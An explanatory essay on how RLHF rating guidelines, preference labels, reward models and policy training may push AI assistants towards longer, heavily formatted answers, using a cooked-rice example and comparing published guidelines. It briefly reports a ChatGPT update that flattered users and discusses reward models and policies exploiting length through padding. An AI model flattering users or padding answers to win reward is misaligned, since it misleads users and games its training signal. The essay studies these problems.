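# How rating guidelines that ask for detail, completeness and organisation lead to longer, more formatted AI answers

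## How preference labels are made and used

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained, in part, on comparisons between answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that raters tend to prefer. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although another language model now often does the rating. Raters usually follow a guideline, a set of written instructions on what makes an answer good, and guidelines often praise answers that are "detailed", "complete" or "well organised". Assistants also have a reputation for long answers full of headings and bullet points. The wording of the guidelines may well be partly responsible, but it affects the assistant only through several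 steps of labelling and training, and other factors can favour longer answers at each step.

One possible prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Cooked rice can be frozen if the cook follows a few rules, according to Healthwell's *Rice*, a page of food-safety advice from Northern Ireland's Education Authority. A short answer can give these rules in two sentences: "Yes, as long as you cool it quickly and get it into the freezer within an hour of cooking. Defrost it in the fridge and reheat it until it is piping hot."

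A long answer to the same prompt might give those four steps as four bullets and then add six more:

- split the rice into small portions so that it cools faster
- stand the container in cold water
- don't leave the rice to cool in the cooker
- never reheat it more than once
- spores of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking
- takeaway rice may have been reheated already

Both answers are correct. Many people asking would not need most of the extra bullets, though the one about reheating only once could keep someone from getting sick.

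### Who rates, and from what instructions

Developers buy many of their human labels from data companies that manage a paid workforce. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert, who has commissioned such data, describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. The buyer and vendor first agree on the guideline, which can be intricate, with many corner cases and priorities. Teams expect to discard a good part of the early batches while they work out what they want.

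A contractor with the rice prompt on screen sees the two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; Anthropic's early work used eight points, which leaves no option for a tie. Before training, developers usually reduce the mark to a preference label, which records only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. A contractor who found the bullets slightly better and one who found them far better therefore produce the same label. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one shown, and both can be wrong.

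The contractor applies the guideline when choosing between the answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course based on the book, calls labeler instructions "the spec that actually shapes the labels", and adds that outsiders normally never see them. A guideline that favours completeness gives the contractor a reason to pick the ten bullets. If it also has a conciseness clause, an instruction to penalise needless length or to ignore length, the contractor has a reason to pick the two sentences too, and has to decide which instruction matters more for the question about rice.

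Users also rate answers, without any guideline. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies can train models directly on these votes. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI used ChatGPT thumbs as a reward signal for an update in April 2025, and had to withdraw the update within days because the model flattered people. He also says that average users on Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, keep preferring longer and more complete answers. Since these users follow no guideline, any explanation of long answers has to allow for users' own preferences as well as instructions to raters.

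Developers also prompt language models, called LLM judges, to compare or score answers in place of human raters. The prompt includes the guideline, so the judge receives its exact wording with every comparison, whereas a contractor may have skimmed the manual weeks earlier. Some developers have the judge score an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, instead of comparing two answers. Lambert writes that nobody outside the labs knows the proportion of human to AI labels used for the latest models.

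### From labels to scores to answers

Nobody can rate every answer that an assistant might write. Developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe is a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. The formula turns the difference between them into the probability that a rater picks A. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point higher, and about 95% when A scores three points higher.

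Training works in reverse, starting from the known choices and adjusting the unknown scores until those choices look likely. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) write the quantity to minimise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner, summed over all labels. If the reward model scores the two rice answers equally and the rater chose the bulleted one, the penalty is 0.69. If the bulleted answer scores one point higher, the penalty falls to 0.31. If seven raters in ten choose the bulleted answer, the lead that fits best is the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

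Only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt is meaningful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that adding the same amount to all of those scores would not change any prediction. Each score also combines many qualities into one number. Lambert's list of these qualities includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the rater's taste.

In the last stage the language model itself, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give the standard objective, which the algorithm maximises on average:

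R(x, y) − λ · D_KL(policy ‖ starting model)

R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. In the second term, D_KL measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model before this stage, and λ sets how heavily that shift is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well.

Training can turn a modest preference in the labels into a strong habit. Suppose raters pick the ten bullets over the two sentences 60% of the time, which gives the bullets a reward about 0.41 higher. The optimal solution to the training objective multiplies the model's initial odds of giving bullets rather than two sentences by exp(0.41/λ). Singhal and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 0.04, which puts that factor in the tens of thousands. A model that started out giving the short answer nine times in ten would then give bullets practically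 every time. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because real training stops well short of the optimum and the factor depends on how the developer scales the scores. Still, maximising reward does nothing to preserve the 40% preference for the short answer.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels. The policy still picks up whatever patterns the labels contain. Neither method requires giving the policy the rating guideline.

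### The choice without the reason

One rater picks the bulleted answer because it warns against reheating rice twice, which the short answer leaves out. Another skims both answers and picks the bulleted one because it looks like more work went into it. Both choices produce the same label, so a single label can't show whether the rater preferred correct content or length. Collecting more labels helps only if the longer answer doesn't always have the better content.

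Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, illustrate the problem with a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by tracking only colour, but it will then wrongly prefer a small red box to a large blue one. A two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, and any feature that correlates with the choice can account for it.

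Length in answers can play the same role as colour in the box example. Suppose that every useful fact in the training answers takes twelve words, and that a reward model scores an answer as a times the number of facts plus b times the number of words. An answer with k more facts is then 12k words longer and scores (a + 12b) × k higher, so the labels can determine only the sum a + 12b. A model that counts only facts (a = 1, b = 0) therefore fits them as well as one that counts only words (a = 0, b = 1/12). Adding sixty words that contain no facts to an answer leaves the first model's score unchanged but raises the second's by five points, enough for it to predict that the padded answer will beat the original 99% of the time.

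In real answers, content and length are never perfectly correlated, but they can still be hard to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that separating two features is impossible when they are perfectly correlated and takes a great deal of data when they are strongly correlated. Policy training makes the problem worse because it moves towards whatever scores well, including padded answers of a kind that raters seldom saw.

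Developers could ask raters to explain their choices. Hwang and colleagues do this, and train the reward model to attribute each choice only to the features that match the stated reason. Their method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the baselines when the misleading correlations changed. But they tested it on robot-manipulation tasks, where a reason such as "because it is the large box" is enough to identify the relevant feature. A rater who chose an answer with bullets might write "because it is more complete", which only repeats what the guideline asks for. Lambert says that developers have not used written feedback extensively.

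### Useful length and length bias

Singhal and colleagues mostly warn about length in their paper, but they grant that rewarding it may be legitimate because longer answers can be more informative. Length bias is a preference for a longer answer beyond what its usefulness justifies. This bias rewards verbosity, which is text that adds length without adding anything the reader needs.

How much detail an answer needs depends on the reader. Someone with a pan of leftover rice wants two sentences, while someone writing rules for a school kitchen may want all ten bullets. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that it also depends on the task, since a summary should be tighter than a piece of creative writing. They add that experts tend to ask about niche topics, which draw long technical answers, and also tend to like such answers. If the person who writes the prompt also rates the reply, the data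 mix the rater's taste with what the question requires.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of information from the effect of length. They had a GPT-4 model judge answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models. Answers repeated three times lost more often than they won, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers written to a request for thorough coverage beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. This judge therefore rewarded the amount of information rather than length alone. But Hu and colleagues measure that amount by conditional entropy, which counts information whether or not anyone wanted it. They also show a case where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred the verbose answer while humans preferred the concise one.

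Later work varies length while holding correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths questions, because an answer to one can be very short or hundreds of words long and still be correct. Each question comes with a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer and a verbose correct answer, which averages 477 words. A reward model without length bias should do equally well with the concise and verbose versions. One built on DeBERTa, an older language model, rewarded verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it. This kind of test is easier to build for maths than for the rice question, where there is no agreed way to vary length while holding usefulness fixed.

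Taking length out of the reward also has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) with two techniques that weaken the link between reward and length. Both made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall, and both more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. However, the reward model was scored against the annotators' own labels, so if those labels are biased towards length, a model that drops the bias will score worse. The results therefore don't establish that the annotators had good reason to prefer longer answers. Asking the annotators may not settle this either, because *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests they may link length with quality unconsciously.

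### The chain from wording to answer

Long answers may also have other causes. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it partly attributed the model's wordiness to trainers who preferred longer answers, and did not mention the guideline. Developers also fine-tune a model on example answers before any preference training, and Manning, which publishes Lambert's book, says this earlier stage establishes formatting. Lambert calls the link from guideline to data to behaviour largely unaudited, because the companies that could check it keep their guidelines and labels private.

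The argument that guideline wording makes AI answers longer and more formatted depends on several claims, any of which could be false. The first is that a cue, meaning a word or criterion in a guideline that favours detail, completeness or organisation, leads raters to choose the longer or more formatted answer more often than they otherwise would. The second is that these choices skew the preference labels towards such answers. The third is that the reward model learns from those labels to give higher scores for length and layout themselves, apart from the content. The last is that the policy learns to write longer, more formatted answers because they score well, and that users then receive those answers.

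## What published guidelines say about length, completeness and layout

The argument that guideline wording lengthens answers depends on guidelines containing wording that favours length, and enough guidelines are public to check this. Most of the public guidelines for general-purpose assistants include a conciseness clause, and hardly any explicitly tell raters to prefer detail. The pressure towards longer answers comes from less direct wording. Several guidelines treat any important omission as a fault but penalise only some kinds of excess. The most explicit requests for detail are in the instructions for people who write prompts and example answers, which happens before raters compare answers.

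### Cues and conciseness clauses

Some guidelines mention detail or length directly. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, advice from a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, includes a sample list of dos and don'ts for people who write example answers. One "do" is "Provide detailed, thoughtful responses", and the matching "don't" is "Give short, unhelpful answers". A contractor who reads both would reasonably conclude that short answers are unhelpful.

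Guidelines more often give indirect cues, asking for a quality that longer answers are more likely to have. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, contractors rank answers partly on accuracy, and one requirement for accuracy is that the answer "includes all relevant information". A short answer can meet that requirement, but a longer one is less likely to leave something out. Even the word "helpful" can be an indirect cue if the rater assumes that more information is more helpful.

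In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a set of more than 40,000 human-labelled comparisons made by the chip company Nvidia. They told annotators generally to prefer answers that are "more readable due to their formatting", and gave paragraphs, lists and tables as examples.

Some guidelines include conciseness clauses, which counter the preference for length in two ways. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI told raters that a helpful output avoids "overly long or rambling answers", which makes excess length a fault (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset and told their LLM judge to "avoid any length bias". A judge that followed this literally would treat length as irrelevant and have no reason to mark an answer down merely for being long.

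A guideline's wording can affect which answer to the question about freezing cooked rice a rater prefers. "Provide detailed responses" clearly favours the ten bullets over the two sentences. "Includes all relevant information" favours the bullets only if the rater thinks someone who asked whether rice can be frozen also needs to hear about takeaways. A clause against rambling favours the two sentences, unless the rater thinks ten useful bullets aren't rambling.

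### A coverage criterion and its copies

OpenAI published two sets of rating instructions in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summarising Reddit posts. Contractors used one set to compare pairs of summaries, and those comparisons trained the reward model. It lists six dimensions, generally in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Conciseness, meaning whether a summary is "short and to-the-point", comes fifth. Accuracy, which comes third, is partly a test of completeness, because OpenAI defined it as whether the summary contains "the same information as the longer post". No summary can literally meet that definition, but a longer one can come closer. OpenAI said it had no hard and fast rules for trading off the dimensions and that raters would learn how to do so through practice and feedback.

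Contractors used the other set to score single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For coverage, they judged how much of the post's important information a summary conveyed. A summary missing at least one important piece of information gets a 4, and one that includes all of it gets a 7. The coverage scale doesn't deduct points for unimportant information, and no scale measures conciseness, so a rater could penalise padding only under overall quality.

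Other researchers copied the scoring instructions. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) gave human raters OpenAI's definition of coverage word for word. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used the same four axes in a prompt for an LLM judge that picks the better of two summaries. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) still used the definition in a prompt for a language model that produces reward labels for summaries. Wording that OpenAI had used to grade summaries is thus now used to generate training signals. Both judge prompts omit the item about being short and to the point, but they keep OpenAI's opening line that a good summary is a shorter piece of text than the original, which puts some limit on length.

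Other criteria can outweigh coverage. One prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* includes a worked example with two summaries of a post about a lost friendship, one of 20 words and one of 32. The longer summary scores higher on coverage (8 to 6) but far lower on coherence (3 to 7) and accuracy (4 to 9). A judge that follows the example has good reason to choose the shorter summary.

OpenAI later wrote a coverage criterion that penalises padding as well as omissions. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), it told contractors that "All information in the summary should be important" and that the summary should omit nothing more important. This differs from the earlier version by a few words. Guidelines can therefore require coverage without rewarding length, provided they also count unimportant material against an answer.

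### Guidelines that leave length to the rater

Unlike summaries, answers from a general assistant have no natural limit on length. The InstructGPT instructions are relevant because OpenAI trained those models shortly before ChatGPT. The excerpt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* defines a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. Its examples of helpful behaviour include using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and avoiding long or rambling answers. None of the examples mentions detail, thoroughness or layout.

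The excerpt's long rule for conflicts covers only those between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't help a rater choose between a fuller answer and a more concise one. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which leaves the choice to their taste. The rating form had boxes to tick for problems such as harmful advice or failure to follow the instruction, but none for excessive length.

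These instructions fit better with OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers than with the idea that OpenAI asked for long answers and got them. However, the excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which differed from those for labelling training data in at least one way. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluations. OpenAI also revised the instructions during the project, so the raters whose choices trained the model may not have seen the line about rambling.

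Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful. The paper describes no instruction to favour detail or conciseness.

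Anthropic influenced the labels through its choice of raters. It guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also judge answers better, so it selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. It didn't filter them by how often they agreed with its researchers, and average agreement was about 63%, which Anthropic calls poor. If labels collected this way favour long answers, the instructions explain little of that preference. The workers' own tastes are a more likely cause, perhaps along with Anthropic's selection of good writers.

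### Guidelines that set a rule for length

Some later guidelines deal with length explicitly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) comes from an open project in which volunteers wrote prompts and assistant replies and ranked one another's replies. Volunteers were told to rank replies mainly on accuracy and helpfulness, not to judge them by length, and to penalise those that bury the requested information under "superfluous details that make up a large part of the message".

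Under that clause, a volunteer should mark a reply down only if surplus material makes up a large part of it and hides what the user asked for. Volunteers were also to penalise replies without "adequate warnings or caveats" and replies that are hard to read for lack of formatting. The first is an indirect cue, since a caveat always adds words, and the second is a layout cue. The two-sentence rice answer has nothing to format, so it could be penalised only for missing caveats, for example if a volunteer thought it should mention *Bacillus cereus*.

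Nvidia has long recorded length separately from other qualities. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators for the first HelpSteer dataset scored more than 37,000 answers on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With the verbosity scale, annotators can record that an answer is long without treating that as good or bad.

The guideline from Wang and colleagues, the latest in the series, is the most detailed of the published ones. Annotators rate each answer on a five-point scale from succinct to verbose, relative to what the prompt calls for. An answer can count as verbose because it repeats itself or because it is full of "rich and insightful detail". In the guideline's example of a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" that also restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. In most cases, this score should have "no direct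 impact on preference ranking". The guideline tells annotators to penalise irrelevant detail under coherence and missing information under completeness.

The ten bullets in the answer to the rice question would get a high verbosity score, but that score alone does not count for or against the answer. Overall helpfulness counts first, and the top mark goes to answers without "any unnecessary information". Completeness counts next, and an annotator can tick a box for missing key information, perhaps because the short answer leaves out the warning about reheating only once. Clarity is third, and here the guideline favours "relevant additional explanations" and good formatting but penalises irrelevant content. Each of these ratings depends on whether the annotator finds the extra bullets relevant. Length matters only if the two answers tie on everything else, in which case the annotator should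 slightly prefer the shorter one.

The guideline gives layout more weight than length. If two answers are both correct and follow the instructions, but one is significantly clearer or better formatted, annotators should rate it "better". Major differences in readability and formatting justify "much better", the highest rating. A difference in length alone can never justify more than "slightly better", so the rule favouring shorter answers does little more than break ties.

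Wang and colleagues asked annotators to write a short reason for each preference, then searched these reasons for keywords. About 31% contained a word related to length. The keywords include "concise" and "short" as well as "detailed" and "thorough", so the figure shows that annotators considered length, but not whether they preferred longer or shorter answers.

*CHEEMS* probably adapted its guideline for human annotators from OpenAI's, since both use the same headings (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness) and several of the same examples. Under helpfulness, the *CHEEMS* guideline told the 29 professional annotators to "Avoid excessive or redundant information". Under truthfulness, it told them to look for sources or evidence where possible, and including these usually makes an answer longer.

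Its 0-to-5 scoring scale can also favour longer answers, though less obviously. An answer with no flaws but no "highlights" gets a 4, and a 5 requires "brilliant points". The two-sentence rice answer would struggle to get a 5 because it has little room for a highlight. When two answers get the same score, annotators compare them directly on overall user preference, without detailed criteria. A slight preference for length could matter most in these close cases.

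### Cues for the people who write prompts and answers

Raters can only choose between the answers they see, and those answers depend partly on how people are told to write prompts. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* describe a workflow in which contractors write a prompt, receive several answers from a model and rank them. Under these guidelines, contractors should write open-ended prompts "to encourage detailed responses" and avoid yes-or-no questions and narrow queries that "limit depth of response".

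"Can I freeze cooked rice?" would break that rule. A dataset built this way would contain few prompts that two sentences can answer, so raters would seldom have reason to choose a very short answer. A reward model trained on these labels could learn that longer answers usually win, even if every rater judged every pair fairly. The rule has this effect by selecting questions that need long answers, without telling raters which answer to prefer. This becomes a problem when users later ask the assistant questions that need only short answers.

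Mercor tells contractors to rank answers by helpfulness first, then accuracy (which includes completeness), then harmlessness. In its instructions for this workflow, it asks contractors to keep their prompts concise but does not ask for concise answers.

The advice in Mercor's *Writing great instructions* is less one-sided than its list of dos and don'ts. Its sample FAQ asks for a balance of thoroughness and brevity, and its sample rubric for reviewing contractors' work scores both completeness and conciseness. The rubric treats "many unnecessary details" as a major error, as it does skipping several major parts of the prompt. But the examples favour longer answers. The style guide's good answer to a question about photosynthesis is 52 words long. Its bad answer, to the one-word prompt "photosynthesis?", is "it's how plants make food from sunlight." This is correct, and Mercor may object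 only to its casual tone or missing capital letter, but a contractor could easily conclude that the problem is its length.

OpenAssistant gave its volunteers similarly mixed signals. Its guideline told those who wrote replies not to overload the user and to keep replies concise, but also to "include further details that relate to and expand upon the user's request". It also told them to use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and tables, where it helped with formatting. *OpenAssistant Conversations* reports that the page for writing replies had a progress bar below the text box "to incentivize longer messages", which the guideline does not mention. A volunteer who read the guideline once would see the bar with every reply, so the bar may well have had more influence than the instruction to be concise.

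### Instructions for LLM judges

Developers who use LLM judges often ask for detail and discourage length in the same prompt. A well-known example is MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. The judge is told to consider an answer's depth and level of detail but ignore its length. These instructions are compatible, because one answer can be more detailed than another of the same length. But more detail usually takes more words, so the judge has to reward detail while ignoring the most visible sign of it.

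Wang and colleagues also wrote a prompt for models that judge answers, which is much shorter than their human guideline. It includes the question "Does the response provide enough detail without being too verbose?" This treats both too little and too much detail as faults, so it is more balanced than a plain request for detail. But the prompt leaves out the human guideline's rules that verbosity usually shouldn't affect the ranking and that ties go to the shorter answer, as well as its preference for lists and tables. The judge must still pick a winner when it gives both answers the same helpfulness score, and without the tie-break rule it can rely only on what it learned in training. That may include some of the missing rules, because Wang and colleagues trained these judges to reproduce the human ratings.

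Wen and colleagues' prompt instructs OpenAI's GPT-4o not to let length affect its evaluation and allows it to declare a tie. The other criteria vary with the type of question. For knowledge questions, the judge considers whether the answer uses "concise language and structure", which would help the two sentences on rice. For language tasks, it considers whether the parts of the answer form a "clear hierarchy", which could favour headings and nested bullets. To remove length bias, Wen and colleagues also discarded some of the labels afterwards, so that the longer and the shorter answer won equally often.

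### Do the guidelines ask for long answers?

The table compares the instructions that raters and judges used to choose between answers from general assistants, except that Mercor's are instructions they might use. It also includes OpenAI's instructions for comparing summaries.

| Source and rater | Wording that favours more | Conciseness clause | What wins in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: contractors | "the same information as the longer post" | "short and to-the-point" | Items higher on the list weigh more; conciseness is fifth of six |
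| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, final evaluation: contractors | Only the general term "helpful" | No "overly long or rambling answers" | Usually truthfulness and harmlessness; no rule for detail against brevity |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: crowdworkers | "more helpful and honest" | None described | The rater's intuition |
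| *OpenAssistant Conversations*: volunteers | Warnings, caveats, formatting | Penalise "superfluous details"; don't rank by length | Accuracy and helpfulness |
| Wang and colleagues: paid annotators | "covers everything required in the instruction"; lists and tables | Penalise irrelevant or repeated content | Overall helpfulness, then completeness, then clarity; ties go to the shorter answer |
| Wen and colleagues: professional annotators | Sources and evidence; "highlights" for the top mark | "Avoid excessive or redundant information" | Overall user preference when scores are equal |
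| Mercor, sample: contractors | "includes all relevant information" | None for answers | Helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness |
| Wang and colleagues: LLM judge | "enough detail" | "without being too verbose" | No order given; the judge must pick a winner |
| Wen and colleagues: GPT-4o | "clear hierarchy", for language tasks | "avoid any length bias" | No order given; the judge may declare a tie |

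None of the seven human guidelines tells raters to prefer the longer answer, and five of them have a conciseness clause. Only Mercor's samples use the word "detailed" as a plain instruction, and that instruction is for people writing prompts and answers.

In most of these guidelines, leaving something out is a clearer fault than including too much. Raters can check for omissions against the prompt, and Wang and colleagues even provide a tick box for them. Excess is a fault only when it is "superfluous", "redundant", "irrelevant" or "overly" long, and to apply any of these words the rater has to decide what the user didn't need. All ten bullets about rice are true and relate to storing or reheating it, so a conscientious rater could find no violation in them and still worry that the two-sentence answer had left out a safety warning. The conciseness clauses target padding and repetition, so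 they do little to discourage an answer that is long because it is thorough.

We can't tell how much this imbalance matters from the guidelines alone, because raters may skim them or follow habits from earlier projects. The annotators in *CHEEMS* had a clause against excess in their guidelines, but still tended to slightly favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate. Measuring the effect of the wording requires experiments that change only the wording.

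### What remains unpublished

The published guidelines are also an unusual sample. Several come from research projects or open datasets, whose makers had reason to document their methods. The InstructGPT and Anthropic instructions date from 2022, and the most detailed guideline for human raters is Nvidia's from 2025. The instructions that the largest laboratories give their raters today are mostly secret. Some companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which Mercor recommends as an example for style guides to follow. But these rules don't show what a rater sees when comparing two answers.

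Even a complete guideline would not cover everything raters learn. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes how OpenAI gave new raters feedback on which summary its researchers had chosen and why, ran a shared chat room and office hours, and dismissed the lowest performers. If the researchers preferred fuller summaries, raters could have learned that preference even if the guideline never mentioned it. Wen and colleagues mention further criteria for particular types of prompt, beyond the general guideline they published.

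Guidelines also change while raters are using them. In *Writing great instructions*, Mercor advises clients to number each version and record which one applied to each label, rather than leave clarifications in a Slack channel or keep editing the same document. A lab that did this could check whether raters chose the longer answer less often after it added a conciseness clause.

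## Why raters read thoroughness as length

Suppose a guideline tells a contractor to choose the more complete of two answers to "Can I freeze cooked rice?", one with two sentences and the other with ten bullets. The contractor will probably choose the bullets, even though the guideline doesn't mention length. To apply it properly, the contractor has to decide what a complete answer would contain, see which answer contains more of it, and check that whatever the longer answer adds is true and useful to the person asking. Raters can see in seconds which answer has more in it, but they often lack the knowledge and time for the rest, so they may be tempted to treat the fuller answer as the more complete one. Several studies of human raters support parts of this account, but they also give good evidence that the fuller answer is often better.

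### Complete compared with what?

Some raters get a fixed standard of completeness. For *LFQA-E* (2024), a test set for methods of judging long answers, annotators had to choose the "more informative and complete answer" or declare a tie. They first picked out the key information in a reference text, then checked whether each answer contained similar statements. An extra sentence that matched nothing in the reference would not make an answer more complete. But these steps can only find omissions, because neither involves looking for unnecessary sentences.

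A contractor comparing two answers about rice usually has no reference answer, so the longer one can easily become the standard for judging the other. Once the contractor has read the bullet about never reheating rice twice, the two-sentence answer looks incomplete without it. If both answers had been short, the contractor might never have noticed the omission. The short answer is much less useful for judging the long one, because it shows that a reply can leave out six of the bullets but not whether this particular reader could do without them.

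The word "complete" is also open to interpretation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether preference labels reflect genuine preferences, pointing out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Similarly, one rater may call an answer complete if it settles the question, while another expects everything worth knowing about frozen rice. The second rater will keep favouring longer answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that showing that rater the same pair twice won't expose the problem, because someone who consistently applies an unintended reading looks reliable.

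They also argue, from decades of psychology research, that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, based on whatever stands out. This may be true of a contractor who has never thought about how much an answer about rice should say, and the answer's length and bullets stand out before the contractor starts reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of such judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI answers. They found 44 cases where an annotator had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences constructed on the spot. They picked these cases for their inconsistency,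 so the proportions don't apply to raters' choices in general. They didn't test length or the word "complete", and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument therefore applies best to close calls, such as a choice between two correct answers about rice.

### Extra content is quick to see and slow to check

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) give an idea of how much work it takes to check an answer properly. They asked the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, then labelled its answers sentence by sentence. An answer counted as comprehensive only if it addressed every part of the question and gave a complete solution. They labelled unneeded text as redundant if it repeated something, irrelevant if it strayed outside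 the question, and excess if it gave information the reader didn't need to understand the answer. A labeller can find repetition by reading carefully, but has to know the subject to recognise excess information.

By these standards, 77% of the answers contained unneeded text and 52% contained an error. The labelling took about 216 person-hours, or roughly 25 minutes per answer. The two labellers' agreement score was 0.45 at first and reached 0.83 only after they refined their categories, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

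Ordinary raters work much faster. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score the overall quality of two answers, and £0.60 to check two answers for a list of errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on the first task and less than three minutes on the second. The instructions for the second task told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but three minutes doesn't leave time to look up many of them.

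Hosking and colleagues also told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, and hid these instructions from the raters. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves and compared the error rates they found with the crowdworkers', leaving out answers where the model refused to respond.

| Style the model was told to use | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
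|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

In every style except the cautious one, the crowdworkers reported factual errors less than half as often as the researchers did, and the gap was widest when the answer sounded authoritative. They also missed most of the repetition in authoritative and complex answers, although finding it takes no outside knowledge. This is a problem for conciseness clauses, which often target repetition. A rater who is willing to penalise padding may still fail to notice it in prose that sounds expert.

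The researchers based their own rates on only a few dozen answers per style, and they knew what they were looking for. They also varied tone, not length, and noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment helps explain why raters don't penalise false or repeated sentences, but it can't show whether they reward length itself.

First impressions may add to the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge its facts independently of the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall opinion early and that this influences their detailed checks. If so, a rater who is impressed by ten tidy bullet points may check each one less carefully.

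*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) found something similar when it tested AI feedback on students' solutions to physics problems. About a fifth of the feedback was wrong, but only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. In one comparison, students who received wrong feedback rated its correctness at 4.0 out of 5, while those who received correct feedback rated it at 4.3. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the first group had only nine students, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

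LLM judges face a similar imbalance when they compare answers to questions about a picture. As Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a judge can assess the level of detail from the answers alone but has to look at the picture to assess accuracy. On one benchmark, the agreement of judges including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human raters was 41 to 59 percentage points lower when the humans had preferred the less informative answer. The same models could often answer the question correctly when asked directly, so in those cases they could have caught the error but still chose the more detailed answer.

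### What programmers missed, and what they noticed

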